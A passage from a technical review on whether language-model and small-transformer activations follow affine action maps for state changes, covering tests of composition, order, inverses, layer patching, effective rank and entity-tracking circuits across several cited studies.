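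*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (Shlomi, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested actions on a much larger scale, with a learned non-linear function instead of affine maps. The data covered nearly three million transitions in nine planning domains, such as stacking blocks and carrying cars on a ferry. A frozen language model, Llama-3.3-70B, reads a description of the complete state, and its final activations, averaged over all tokens, serve as the state's embedding. A small neural network then predicts a compressed embedding of the next state from the embeddings of the current state and the action.

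The score is how often the true next state is among the five closest to the prediction, out of 128 candidates. Guessing would succeed 3.9% of the time. The score was 99.7% for unseen transitions from problems the network had trained on. It fell to 54.6% on new problems from the same domain, with new objects and starting positions, and to 6.6% when the network had trained on a different domain. The drop to 54.6% is partly due to a harder test, because the wrong candidates for a new problem all come from that problem.

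Shlomi and colleagues compared several methods on new problems in three of the domains. The table shows how often the true state was among the top five and how often it was first.

| Method | In the top five | First |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 36.5% | 3.3% |
| Average translation for each type of action | 47.2% | 5.5% |
| Average translation for each exact action | 46.3% | 7.2% |
| Learned network on Llama embeddings | 56.8% | 21.4% |
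| Same network on short character sequences | 79.4% | 41.9% |
| Rules learned from lists of facts | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Predicting no change puts the right state in the top five more than a third of the time, because an action leaves most of a situation as it was. Translations improve on this, and the learned network does better still, especially at ranking the true state first. The results are rough, since each domain had only one or two test problems, but the methods rank in the same order as in the container experiment, where a fixed displacement was also much worse than a map that depends on the source.

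The same network did much better when its input was counts of short character sequences in the text instead of the Llama embeddings. So the network could learn the transitions, and the embeddings were the limitation. An action changes only a few facts in a long description, so the changes barely affect an average over the whole text. With another encoder, BGE-M3, the embeddings of consecutive states had a cosine similarity of 0.997 to 0.999. Listing the same facts in a different order moved the embedding 1.13 times as far as an action did.

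Yang uses the activation from a single token, so averaging cannot dilute the state in the same way. But the longer and shorter prompts in the container experiment differ in more than the state, and the relative error includes all of those differences.

New objects caused a further difficulty. On unseen ferry problems, 57.6% of the test transitions used an exact action that never occurred in training, such as boarding a particular car, although the type of action always had. The learned rules still apply because they replace names with variables, so one rule for boarding covers every car. Shlomi and colleagues suggest that an encoder would similarly need to represent an object's role separately from its name. An affine map for "fill with blue" needs the same separation to work on a container absent from the training data.

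## Do the maps compose, reverse and respect order?

At layer 28 of Qwen3-4B, one affine map per action removes about half the distance to the next activation for an unseen container. That could be enough to predict longer sequences if the second map corrects the first map's errors, as an ideal setter corrects an error in colour, but not nearly enough if it makes them larger.

### How an error passes through the second map

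Let h₀ be the activation before any action, h₁ the natural endpoint after action a, and h₂ the natural endpoint after a and then b. Suppose the map for a misses h₁ by e_a, and the map for b, when it starts from the true h₁, misses h₂ by e_b. Because A_b is affine, adding e_a to its input adds W_b e_a to its output. Chaining the maps therefore gives

A_b(A_a(h₀)) = A_b(h₁ + e_a) = A_b(h₁) + W_b e_a = h₂ + e_b + W_b e_a.

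Applying the map for action a and then the map W_b for action b gives an error of W_b e_a + e_b, where e_a and e_b are the one-step errors. The two terms can cancel or reinforce each other, and W_b can shrink, preserve or stretch e_a. We can't tell which of these happens from a low one-step error. The fitting data determine W_b only along the directions in which the activations in that data vary, and e_a may point in other directions.

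Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general bound for agents that plan by chaining predictions. If each step misses by at most Δ, and one step enlarges the distance between two inputs by at most a factor K, then n steps miss by at most

Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

K can be the smaller of the fitted model's factor and the real process's factor. The bound is tight for deterministic linear models. The table gives the bound in multiples of Δ.

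| K | After 2 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 31 | 1,023 |

A rotation has K = 1. In a chain of ideal setters, errors in the colour never accumulate, but errors in the container or the wording can.

Yang's control world, in which swaps of five objects are exactly affine, matches this calculation. Without noise, the normalised two-step error was 5 × 10⁻⁸. With noise, the two-step error was about 1.42 to 1.43 times the one-step error at every noise level. Swaps preserve lengths, and two unrelated errors of equal length add up like the short sides of a right triangle, so the combined error is √2, or about 1.41, times as long as either one.

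### Two actions on a container

Yang tested all 20 ordered sequences of two different actions on the containers. The table gives the average relative errors at layer 28.

| Prediction | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Both action maps in turn | 0.811 |
| Only the last action's map | 0.685 |
| Direct two-action map | 0.443 |

The one-step error at this layer was 0.519. If two actions move the activation about as far as one does, and W_b preserves the length of e_a, then two unrelated errors of this size would combine to 0.73, and two errors in the same direction would combine to 1.04. The observed error of 0.811 lies between these values, so the one-step errors are enough to explain the poor result.

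The direct two-action map, a single matrix and added vector fitted from the start of a sequence to its end, came closer to the natural endpoint than the one-step maps did to theirs, so an affine map can approximate the endpoint. But its predictions differed from those of the chained one-step maps by an average of 0.794, and Yang had required a gap of less than 0.50.

Direct prediction can beat chaining even in systems that have a step-by-step rule. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) compares the two methods on three simulated control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Chaining uses one network that predicts the next state. Direct prediction uses a set of networks, one for each number of steps up to eight, that predict the later state from the first state and the list of actions. The direct networks were more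 accurate over long horizons, and agents that used them for learning did as well or better. The one-step network is imperfect, and after the first step its input is a prediction that may not match any state that can really occur. Direct prediction avoids this second source of error. The direct map's lead in Qwen3-4B therefore shows that chaining loses accuracy there, but it doesn't rule out a step-by-step rule or a better one-step map.

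The comparison with the last action alone weakens the case for composition more. If someone fills a cup with red and then with blue, the cup is blue whether or not the first fill happened, so applying only the second map should give the right colour. On the dial, skipping a press would give the wrong position. For setters, composing the maps is therefore useful only if it predicts the activation better than the last map alone, for example by capturing any trace the first action leaves.

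The shortcut applies A_b to h₀ instead of h₁, which gives

A_b(h₀) = h₂ + e_b + W_b(h₀ − h₁).

Here the real displacement, h₀ − h₁, takes the place that the first map's error, e_a, has in the chain. At layer 28, e_a is typically about half as long as h₀ − h₁, which should favour the chain, but the chain did worse. Either W_b shrinks h₀ − h₁ much more than it shrinks e_a, or e_a tends to reinforce e_b. The first explanation would make sense for a fitted setter, because its matrix erases differences between colours and there is no reason to expect it to erase other kinds of error.

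Better one-step maps did not compose well either. At layer 4, the one-step error was 0.299 and the chained error was 0.542. At layer 16, the error more than doubled, from 0.347 to 0.726, so adding two errors of the one-step size cannot explain it. The second map may have amplified the first error, or it may have been less accurate on prompts that already contained an action. Two actions may also have moved the activation less than one did, which would raise the relative error. The gap between the chained and direct maps was 0.541 at layer 4 and 0.717 at layer 16, and neither layer met Yang's combined criterion in any of the three datasets. On sentence templates excluded from the fitting, the chained error exceeded 1.33, which is worse than predicting no change.

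Refitting the layer-28 maps on more data had brought nearly all one-step errors below the threshold of 0.50. The chains hardly benefited.

| Maps at layer 28 | One step | Two steps, chained | Gap to the direct map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.519 | 0.811 | 0.794 |
| Refitted | 0.474 | 0.798 | 0.820 |
| Refitted with weights | 0.469 | 0.787 | 0.806 |

The refit lowered the one-step error by 0.045 but the chained error by only 0.013, and the gap to the direct map grew. All three versions failed the composition test by a wide margin in all three datasets.

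### Order and reversal in the containers

The chained predictions contain some information about order. When Yang applied the same two maps in the wrong order, the result was further from the natural endpoint by 0.0895 on average (95% interval 0.035 to 0.144). The correct order came closer for all ten pairs of actions in all three datasets.

Most of this advantage comes from emptying. The correct order had an advantage of 0.198 in the four pairs that combine emptying with a fill, but only 0.017 in the six pairs of two fills. For "red, then blue", the chain in the right order was thus barely closer to the natural endpoint than the chain in the wrong order, although the two should end in different colours. A state probe's advantage in accuracy showed the same pattern, at 37.1 percentage points for pairs with emptying and 2.0 for two fills. The overall gain of 16.1 points fell short of the 20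 that Yang required. Yang hypothesizes that the model represents clearing a container differently from replacing its contents, which could explain the gap between the two kinds of pair.

The commutator should be larger for two actions on the same container than for actions on different containers. Yang matched pairs of the two kinds and found that it was larger for the same container by 0.077 on average (95% interval 0.034 to 0.124), but it was larger in only 44.6% of the matched pairs. A minority of large differences must produce the positive average, so the average is a poor guide to any particular pair.

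There is no result for inverses. Yang planned to test the few sequences of setters that return a container to its earlier state, but first checked whether the model's answers confirmed that prompts with zero, one and two actions had their intended effect. The best prompt format worked 49.3% of the time overall and 28.5% in the weakest condition. The plan required 80%, so Yang did not run the test. The prompts' failure is not evidence for or against the existence of inverse maps.

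### Transformers trained to rearrange five objects

Yang trained ordinary transformers from scratch on two reversible worlds, which allow tests that setters do not. Each model reads a starting state and a series of actions, and learns to predict only the final state.

| | Five objects | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| States | 120 orders | 121 cells (11 × 11) |
| Actions | 10 swaps of two objects | 10 reversible moves |
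| Pairs of actions that commute | 15 of 45 | 21 of 45 |
| Parameters per model | 25.3 or 85.2 million | 3.2, 25.3 or 85.2 million |
| Training runs | 3 per size | 3 per size |
| Training examples | 33.6 million | 16.8 million |

The five-object world has the same states and swaps as the control world, but here the transformer had to learn its own representation of them.

All six models met three preconditions. They solved the task with distinguishable internal states, their predictions were closer to the endpoint reached by taking the actions in the correct order than to the one reached in reverse, and their internal layout of the 120 orders was the same, up to a rigid motion, after zero, one or two swaps. The first two properties appeared after 6.3 to 12.6 million examples. The shared layout appeared at 12.6 million in the medium models and 25.2 million in the large ones. The models therefore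 kept track of the order of their actions, unlike many of the transformers that Zhang and Li trained on permutations.

The action maps still failed on held-out orders. The final one-step normalised error was 1.084 for the medium models and 1.002 for the large ones, and the two-step errors were 1.070 and 1.022. If the errors are normalised by the spread around the average endpoint, predicting that average every time would score about 1, so the maps did no better than a constant. In the control world, affine maps had predicted the same swaps almost exactly.

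A follow-up analysis of the trained networks gave lower errors overall and separated two causes of the failure.

| Test | Normalised error |
|---|---|
| One step from orders used in the fitting | 0.260 |
| One step from held-out orders | 0.786 |
| Two steps, chained, from held-out orders | 0.835 |
| Two steps, with the true middle state supplied | 0.540 |
| Separate map fitted for the second step | 0.497 |

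Most of the error comes from the first step from an unfamiliar order, where the error is three times as large as on familiar ones. Supplying the true middle state sets e_a to zero and leaves only e_b, so the error falls from 0.835 to 0.540. If the two parts of the chained error, W_b e_a and e_b, were unrelated, W_b e_a would contribute about 0.64. The first error is 0.786, so the second map would shrink it a little but leave most of it.

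The second step has a lower error (0.540) than the first (0.786) because a swap often turns a held-out order into one on which the maps were fitted. If two thirds of the middle states were orders used in fitting, as the control world's split would suggest, errors of 0.260 on those and 0.786 on the rest would combine to about 0.50.

Yang also tried matrices of rank 119, enough to keep 120 points apart, and small non-linear networks, but these more flexible maps did not consistently help. Yang stopped training at 33.6 million examples, and longer training might have produced maps that work on held-out orders. There is no sign that a network can't learn the required structure in principle. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) analyses simple networks that learn to compose the elements of any finite group, including groups in which order matters. These networks break the task into the group's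 irreducible representations, the smallest sets of matrices from which one can build every other representation. For reorderings of five objects, one such representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the control world's grids of zeros and ones consist of this representation and a constant. Yang's transformers predicted final orders well, but the tested affine maps did not reveal any similar structure in them.

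### Perfect ranking on a grid

In the other world, the state is a pair of coordinates (x, y), each from 0 to 10, and arithmetic wraps around at 11. Four actions shift the position, one swaps the coordinates, one negates both, and four are shears, such as adding y to x. Shifts alone would make this world two dials side by side. With one circle for x and one for y, a shift is a rotation. A shear is harder because

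cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

with x and y here standing for angles. The right-hand side contains products of the circle coordinates, so no affine map of the two circles can produce it. A model could still make shears linear by adding circles for combinations such as x + y.

The grid models were trained on sequences of up to six actions. The medium and large ones predicted more than 99% of final positions correctly at those lengths, but only 6.5% to 7.3% on sequences of seven to twelve actions. They also scored near chance on tests of whether a loop of actions returns to its start and whether different routes to the same cell agree. Yang therefore does not treat these models as having learned the world, and uses them only to study the measurements.

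Yang computed the normalised commutator of the fitted maps for every pair of actions. Within each of the nine models, every pair that does not commute had a larger value than every pair that does. A random ranking would get half of these comparisons right. The maps nevertheless failed the tests of one-step prediction, composition and inverses.

The control world, with errors near zero, has the same perfect ranking score, so the score cannot distinguish maps that reach their endpoints from maps that miss them badly. A perfect score only requires the commutators of 24 pairs to be larger than those of the other 21, and for commuting actions the errors of the two orders can cancel. Similarly, when Lee made a recurrent model's projection onto valid states slightly softer, the share of correct final states fell from 100% to 4%, but a measure of how far non-commuting actions are from cancelling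 out fell only from 8.48 to 8.18.

The inverse test applies the map for an action, then the map for its inverse, and measures the distance from the result to the starting activation. As in any chain of maps, errors from the first step carry into the second. The test also assumes that the model's own activation returns to its starting value after an action is done and undone. If the activation retains information about the actions, even maps that predict it exactly at every step would miss the starting point. A failed inverse test is therefore harder to interpret than a failed one-step prediction.

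### The untrained network's low errors

Yang also expected networks whose maps satisfy the algebra more closely to behave more consistently in the grid world. Across 99 training checkpoints, the two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.09 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.25). But the measurement was flawed, as one training run shows.

| | Before training | After the states became distinct |
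|---|---|---|
| States decoded correctly | 3.3% | 89.5% |
| One-step normalised error | 0.091 | 0.813 |
| Two-step normalised error | 0.120 | 0.920 |

The untrained network's activations for the 121 cells lie close together, so a prediction anywhere near that cluster is close to every target. This gives its action maps the lowest errors in the study of trained transformers, so errors alone do not show which maps are best. The normalised error does not correct for the clustering, because it divides by a fixed spread.

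Suppose the fixed spread is 1, but the activations of all cells lie within 0.1 of a common point. A map that always predicts this point has a normalised error of at most 0.1, even though it contains no information about cells or actions. As training moves the cells' activations apart, the same map gets a much higher error. These errors are only comparable between networks whose states are about equally distinct, so Yang requires decodable states and success at the task before interpreting the errors.

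### Homomorphism error

A related measure comes from research on how language models understand new combinations of familiar words. A function f is a homomorphism if combining x and y and then applying f gives the same result as applying f to each and then combining the results. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) ask whether a model's hidden states combine according to rules that match the rules for words.

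Their models translate commands into lists of steps, so that "jump twice" becomes "jump jump" and "look then walk" becomes "look walk". For a modifier m such as "twice" and an expression e such as "jump", let Φ(e) be the hidden state for e. An and Du train an operator T_m, which can be linear, bilinear or a small neural network, to predict the hidden state of the combination. The homomorphism error is the average of

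‖T_m(Φ(e)) − Φ(m(e))‖²,

taken over many examples and over all three kinds of operator. T_m plays the part of an action map, with "twice" as the action. A second version measures how well the hidden states of two expressions predict the state of the two joined by "then". Lee uses a similar error for sequences of actions, but combines the parts with the known multiplication of the group, so there is no operator to train.

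The models were tiny transformers with 128 numbers per activation. An and Du tested them on commands with 5 to 12 basic verbs, longer than any in training. In one experiment they inserted up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands. Average accuracy on the long commands fell from about 47% without these words to 42% with 15 of them, while the homomorphism error for modifiers rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. The error for "then" barely changed. A curve fitted to accuracy against modifier error had an R² of 0.73.

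This R² is less informative than it looks. More noise raised one quantity and lowered the other, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other. Accuracy also varied by only about five percentage points, and the R² was measured on the same conditions used to fit the curve.

An and Du therefore also added the modifier error to the training objective at two of the four layers, which trains the network to make its combinations predictable. Across five random seeds, this lowered the modifier error (p = 0.0001) and the error for "then" (p = 0.001), and raised accuracy on the long commands (p = 0.023). This is better evidence that the extra objective helps than the correlation is, but only for very small models on an artificial language.

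It's less clear that the benefit comes from better composition. In An and Du's description, the target state for "jump twice" is the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and the operator receives both vectors as input during training. A linear map can compute an average exactly, whatever the model has learned about repetition. They describe no correction for activation size, so a network could reduce its homomorphism error just by making its activations smaller. The operators also predict one combination at a time and never receive their own output, so a low error does not show that they compose.

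### Facts that take two steps

All these tests of composition compare a chain with an endpoint. They don't show whether the model itself goes through the middle state.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for the middle step, f(x), in factual questions of the form g(f(x)). For example, f takes a song to its artist and g takes the artist to the artist's birth year. They used 18 tasks, including arithmetic and translation, and gave the model ten worked examples in each prompt.

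Language models often answer two steps correctly on their own but fail the question that combines them. When Llama 3 (3B) got both steps right separately, it got the combined question wrong in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from the same period.

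To see how the model reaches a correct answer, Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded its middle-layer activations with the matrix that normally turns the final activation into a next word. When the task asked for the Spanish word for an English word's antonym, the English antonym appeared in the decoded activations before the Spanish answer. When the task asked for the birth year of a film's director, the model gave the correct year, but the director's name never appeared. In most examples, the middle step was either clearly present or clearly absent, and its presence was only weakly related to accuracy.

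A patching experiment supports this reading for the antonyms. The researchers ran the model on one word with German as the target language, took the activation in which the word's antonym was most visible, and put it into a run on another word with Spanish as the target. The Spanish translation of the first word's antonym became more likely, so the model had applied the second function to the transplanted middle result. The effect was modest, since the original answer lost several times as much as this new one gained. The German translation of the transplanted antonym also became more likely, so the activation carried more than the middle result.

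Whether the model takes the middle step, f(x), depends on how well a single translation in its word vectors fits the task. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted one translation from the vector for x directly to the output vector for g(f(x)), then tested it on held-out examples. The better the translation worked, the less visible the middle step was in the activations (r² = 0.65 across tasks in Llama 3, and 0.66 on average over the other models). With linear maps instead of translations, the average was 0.53. With another method of decoding the activations, the figure for translations fell to 0.30.

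In those tasks, the direct map works well and the model seems to skip the middle step. The direct map also works much better than the chain for the containers, but Yang did not test whether Qwen3-4B uses the state produced by the first action when it processes the second.

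## What the failures show about the representations

The action maps in Qwen3-4B miss the natural endpoint by about half a displacement, and several causes would produce an error of that size. The activations may lie on curved surfaces that an affine map can't follow. Each container may have its own coordinates. The model may also keep the state at another layer or at earlier tokens, which the maps don't cover. Each of these causes would lead to different results, so the data can partly distinguish them.

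| Possible cause | Expected result | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Activations lie on curved surfaces | Flexible maps beat affine ones | No sign of it, but the tests are weak |
| Coordinates differ between containers | Maps work much better within a container | Explains a small part of the error |
| Each state has its own unrelated direction | Maps fail on unseen states | Fits the transformers trained on five objects, but not the containers |
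| The state is at another layer | Some layer has accurate maps and affects the output | True of none of the four layers tested |
| The state is at another token | Changing an earlier token changes the answer | Untested in Qwen3-4B, with support from other models |
| The state is spread over several tokens | No single activation is enough | Untested in Qwen3-4B, with support from other models |

### Curved geometry

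Many quantities follow curves in a language model's activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports this for concepts that vary smoothly, such as temperature, and finds that moving an activation along the curve changes the model's output smoothly too. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) shows that moving in a straight line can distort the output. In one experiment, the model's predictions follow a normal distribution, and the researchers try to raise its mean from 300 towards 700 by adding the difference between the average activations for these two means. When the mean reaches 500, the predictions are spread much too widely, because the straight line has left the curve. Moving along the curve keeps the spread about right.

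Curvature is a problem for translations, but not necessarily for affine maps. On the dial, a rotation, which is an affine map, moves every position along the circle. The containers have only five states, and an affine map can send five affinely independent points to any five points, even if the original points lie on a curve. For curvature to make affine maps fail, it would have to involve the rest of the activation, for example if the effect of "fill with blue" depended non-linearly on the wording of the prompt.

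If curvature caused the failures, a flexible method should have beaten the affine map, but kernel regression did no better. Affine maps also predicted the control world's states well even after Yang bent its space. Neither result is strong evidence against curvature, because kernel regression had few examples for so many dimensions and Yang tested only one family of smooth bends in the control world.

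### Coordinates that differ between containers

The maps would also fail on a new container if the model represented "blue" in one direction for cups and in another for jars. Yang tested this at layer 28 with seven splits of the seven containers, rotating their roles. In each split, Yang fitted the maps on four containers, chose the settings on a fifth and tested on the other two. Yang also fitted a second set of maps on the same amount of data, taken from other examples of the two test containers.

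The relative error was 0.473 across containers and 0.424 within them. Knowing the container reduces the squared error by only about a fifth, so most of the error has some other source. Yang had decided in advance to look for a ratio of within-container to across-container error below 0.85, but the ratio was about 0.90 in all three datasets.

Yang also compared the fitted maps by measuring the distance between their matrices and added vectors. Maps of the same action for different containers had median distances of 0.0269 to 0.0281 in the three datasets. Maps of different actions for the same container were further apart, at 0.0287 to 0.0297. If the maps depended mainly on the container, those for the same container should be closer together than those for the same action.

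The gap between these distances is evidence against maps that are purely specific to one container, but at only 4% to 9%, it is too small to show that the container doesn't matter. The experiment also can't isolate the container's identity, because the container's name, the tokens in that name and the surrounding text vary together.

The planning experiments of Shlomi and colleagues also suggest that an action's displacement has one part that belongs to the type of action and another that depends on the objects involved. One of their baselines adds an average displacement, computed either for each exact action or for each type of action. In the Ferry and Logistics domains, most test transitions from new problems used exact actions that never occurred in training, and averaging by type put the right state in the top five more often than averaging by exact action, by 5.7 and 3.3 percentage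 points. In Goldminer, only 11.7% of the exact actions were new, and averaging by type did worse by 6.6 points.

### States in unrelated directions

Yang fitted the maps on data that included all five container states (empty and the four colours), so unrelated directions for the states cannot explain the error. Unrelated directions might explain the failure in the transformers trained to rearrange five objects, where the maps were three times as accurate on familiar orders as on held-out ones.

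If each order had a direction at right angles to all the others, the fitted map could do no better on a held-out order than predicting the average endpoint. The final maps scored roughly that. The follow-up analysis found a lower error of 0.786, so the orders may share some structure. The errors alone don't establish that the directions are at right angles, since a strongly curved arrangement could also produce good fits on the orders used for fitting and poor predictions on held-out ones. But small non-linear networks did not consistently improve the predictions.

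Shlomi and colleagues tested the case where the directions really are unrelated by replacing each state's text embedding with a separate row in a look-up table and training the same prediction network on it. In Logistics, the network ranked the true next state first in 8.3% of the tests on seen problems, compared with more than 90% when it used embeddings from a language model. On unseen problems, it scored 0.2% with the table, below the 0.8% expected from guessing, and 16.5% with the language model's embeddings. The language model's embeddings therefore do relate new states to familiar ones, but far too weakly for reliable prediction.

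### The layers with the best maps

The one-step error in Qwen3-4B is lowest in the early layers, but Yang found that replacing activations there had no effect on the output. For pairs of prompts about containers in different states, Yang replaced the final-token activation in one prompt with the one from the other and measured how far the output moved from the first state towards the second. As a control, Yang used an activation for a wrong state to measure how much any change of activation moves the output. The effect in the table is the movement beyond this control.

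| | Layer 4 | Layer 16 | Layer 28 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error of the one-step map | 0.299 | 0.347 | 0.519 | 0.549 |
| Average length of the activation | 12.0 | 40.2 | 159.3 | 147.7 |
| Average distance moved by the action | 0.69 | 4.15 | 36.1 | 25.8 |
| Effective rank | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.82 | 2.26 |
| Effect on the output (logits) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 4.41 |

A logit is the score that a model gives a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. If the difference between two words' logits grows by 2.33, the odds of the first word against the second grow about tenfold, and if it grows by 4.41, they grow about eightyfold. The effects at layers 28 and 36 were clear in all three datasets, each with 160 pairs of prompts. The 95% intervals for layers 4 and 16 included zero in all three.

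So no effect appeared at the layers with the most accurate maps. Nothing at the final token in layers 4 and 16 had a detectable state-specific influence on the answer. This doesn't rule out the state being present in Qwen3-4B at layer 4, because later layers can still copy the colour words from the prompt to the final token after its activation at layer 4 is replaced. The larger effect at layer 36 needs a similar qualification, because this is the last layer and no later layer can undo the replacement before the model computes its output.

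The container's state may reach the final token somewhere between layers 16 and 28, and the accurate early maps may describe other changes between the two prompts. Yang sampled no layers in that interval, so a layer there could still have both an accurate map and an effect on the output. Among the four sampled layers, choosing one for its accurate maps would mean choosing one with no detected effect on the answer.

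### What effective rank measures

The early maps may also be accurate because they have little to predict. The effective rank estimates how many directions the activations vary in. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the activations along their principal axes, the perpendicular directions that account for as much variance as possible, one after another. The version Yang uses, also called the participation ratio, is

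(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the activations vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the effective rank is k. If one direction carries 90% of the variance and a second carries the other 10%, the effective rank is 1/(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.22. Adding many directions with tiny variances hardly changes the result.

The effective rank also bounds the largest share of variance in any one direction. At layer 4 the effective rank is 1.057, so the squares of the shares add up to 1/1.057, or 0.946. The largest share must lie between that sum and its square root, 0.973, so a single direction carries about 95% to 97% of the variance. At layer 36 the largest share is between 44% and 67%.

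The low effective rank of the activations matters because the relative error combines the errors in all directions. The layer-4 map accounts for about 91% of the squared displacement (1 − 0.299²). If the displacements are concentrated in as few directions as the activations are, a map could reach this figure by predicting a single component well while getting the container's state wrong. We don't know whether they are, since the effective rank describes only the spread of the activations. Yang treats the low rank as an unresolved alternative explanation for the good fit.

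If the activations varied only among five equally common states at equal distances from each other, they would vary equally in four directions and have an effective rank of 4. None of the four layers has an effective rank close to 4, so most of the variance must come from something other than five equidistant states, such as the prompt's wording or a large difference between empty and full containers. A map's error is therefore not a reliable measure of whether it gets the colours right.

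Differences in activation size between layers do not explain the pattern. Activations are about 13 times as long at layer 28 as at layer 4, but dividing them by their typical size at each layer left the errors almost unchanged, at about 0.295, 0.349, 0.519 and 0.549.

### Words or states at layer 4

The maps could also be accurate at an early layer because activations there reflect recent words. "Fill with blue" adds the word "blue" near the end of the prompt, which may change the final token's activation in a regular way even if that activation doesn't represent what any container holds.

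Yang therefore collected prompts in which the last state word is not the answer. For example, someone fills the cup with blue and then the jar with green, and the question is about the cup. A probe that reads the container's current state should output "blue", while a probe that relies on the latest word should output "green". At layer 4, the probe predicted the current state in 24% to 27% of these cases, depending on the dataset, while Yang had required 80%. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached 18% to 22%, and chance for five states is 20%.

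These scores are little evidence that layer 4 encodes the current state, but they don't show that it encodes the latest word instead, since a probe that fails to find "blue" doesn't necessarily find "green". The probe also scored slightly better than it did with shuffled labels, so the layer may still weakly encode the state.

The other two tests don't settle the question either. In one, Yang replaced the layer-4 activations with an average of the last 16 tokens' input vectors, which the model assigns before the first layer. Maps fitted on these averages failed for at least one of the five actions in every dataset, so an average of nearby words is not enough to explain the good maps. But averaging discards word order, and by layer 4 the model can have combined the words in other ways.

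In the other test, adding 64 tokens of neutral text before the question raised the layer-4 error from 0.299 to 0.434. A stable record of the state should persist through the added text, so the increase suggests that the maps depend partly on how recent the action is. The relative error may also have risen because the extra text made the action change the final activation less, so that the same absolute error became a larger fraction of the change. The average error was still well below 1, so the maps continued to predict much of the change.

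### A state that stays at the earlier tokens

In models such as Qwen3-4B, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Adding an action to the end of a text therefore doesn't change any earlier activations. For example, the vectors at "the cup is red" stay the same when "fill it with blue" is added after it.

A map that works on one activation would miss any state that the model keeps across several tokens. At every layer, each token adds a key, which lets later tokens find it, and a value, which they copy from it, to the KV cache. The model can keep the state in this cache and compute a container's current contents only when they are needed. Because the cache grows with each token, the difference h′ − h is not defined between caches of different sizes, so a test would need a different kind of endpoint and error measure. Yang lists the KV cache, other tokens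 and paths through attention as untested in Qwen3-4B.

Other models do seem to work this way. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studied four Gemma and Llama models on short texts about objects in boxes. For example, a model reads that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and that someone swaps the contents of R and S. It is then asked what Box R contains. The model could rewrite its record of R and S when it reads the swap, or it could keep the original pairs and use the swap only when it reaches the question.

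The second method can be simple. If the original pairs are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the swap exchanges 0 and 1 and leaves 2 alone. To answer the question about R, the model takes R's number, 0, changes it to 1, and looks up the object in pair 1, which is the sock. The action is a regular map, but it acts on a pointer, the pair's number, when the model retrieves the object, so no activation has to represent the full situation after the swap.

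To see which method the models use, Oh and Demberg copied activations between prompts that differed only in one box or one object. In Gemma 2 9B, information about the object reached the answer directly from the place where the text first mentioned it, while information about the boxes passed through several tokens after the swap. Copying the activation at the final colon, where the model answers, had a stronger effect than copying the one at the end of the swap sentence. If the model had rewritten the pairs at the swap, information about the sock should have passed through the updated record of Box R instead of coming directly from the sock's first mention.

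The researchers also found a group of attention heads that behaves like the pointer. When they copied these heads' attention pattern, meaning which tokens the heads read from, from a prompt with the answer in another position, the logit of the object in that position rose by 6.79. When the two prompts had different objects but the answer was in the same position, copying the pattern raised the logit of the other prompt's object by only 0.26. So these heads mainly determine which position the model reads from. With only 38 of its 672 attention heads working normally, Gemma 2 9B still chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

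The token where a probe works best may not be the one the model uses. Tang and colleagues trained probes on the instruction "Remove the jar from Box 2" to tell whether the jar was in the box, absent or removed. The probes detected the removal at both the word "jar" and the box number, but more accurately at the number. When the researchers erased this information from CodeLlama-13B's activations at the object's name, the removed object reappeared in the model's answer. Erasing it at the number, where it ties the removal to a particular box, had no detectable effect.

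This explains some of the models' mistakes. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0", the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B omitted the hat from Box 3's contents in 84% of such tests, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the removal signal corrected 66% of CodeLlama's failures. When a later instruction put a removed object into another box, CodeLlama still omitted the object 62% of the time, but Llama-3.1-70B did so only 1% of the time.

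An action map has to reproduce such mistakes, because its target is the natural endpoint, which is whatever the model computes. A map that followed the rules of the boxes correctly would miss that target. In CodeLlama, a map for removal would have to act on the object in every box, even though the action affects only one box.

### A learned map on text embeddings

Shlomi and colleagues tested a different kind of map, a learned network in a system called EmbedPlan. The network was nearly perfect on problems it had seen, much weaker on unseen problems and close to chance in unseen domains. Training it on eight domains instead of one raised its top-five score in an unseen domain only from 6.6% to 9.2%.

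Unlike Yang's single-token activations, the network's inputs are averages over all tokens. A learned projection compresses these averages to 128 dimensions. Shlomi and colleagues train the projection together with the prediction network, so training can produce coordinates in which the effects of actions are easy to predict. It does so for familiar problems, but the coordinates carry over poorly to new ones.

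The score on seen problems also looks less impressive next to simple baselines. In the three domains where the researchers compared methods, predicting no change put the right state in the top five 73.7% of the time, and adding the average displacement for the exact action did so 95.1% of the time. How often each method ranks the right state first is more informative.

| Method | Seen problems | Unseen problems |
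|---|---|---|
| No change | 46.9% | 3.3% |
| Average displacement for each type of action | 61.7% | 5.5% |
| Average displacement for each exact action | 76.1% | 7.2% |
| Learned network | 95.4% | 21.4% |

Part of the drop on unseen problems comes from their harder candidates. When the true state was not in the top five on these problems, the network's first choice typically differed from it in only two facts. The network often got the general situation right but confused two cars or two locations.

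### Snapping to a real state

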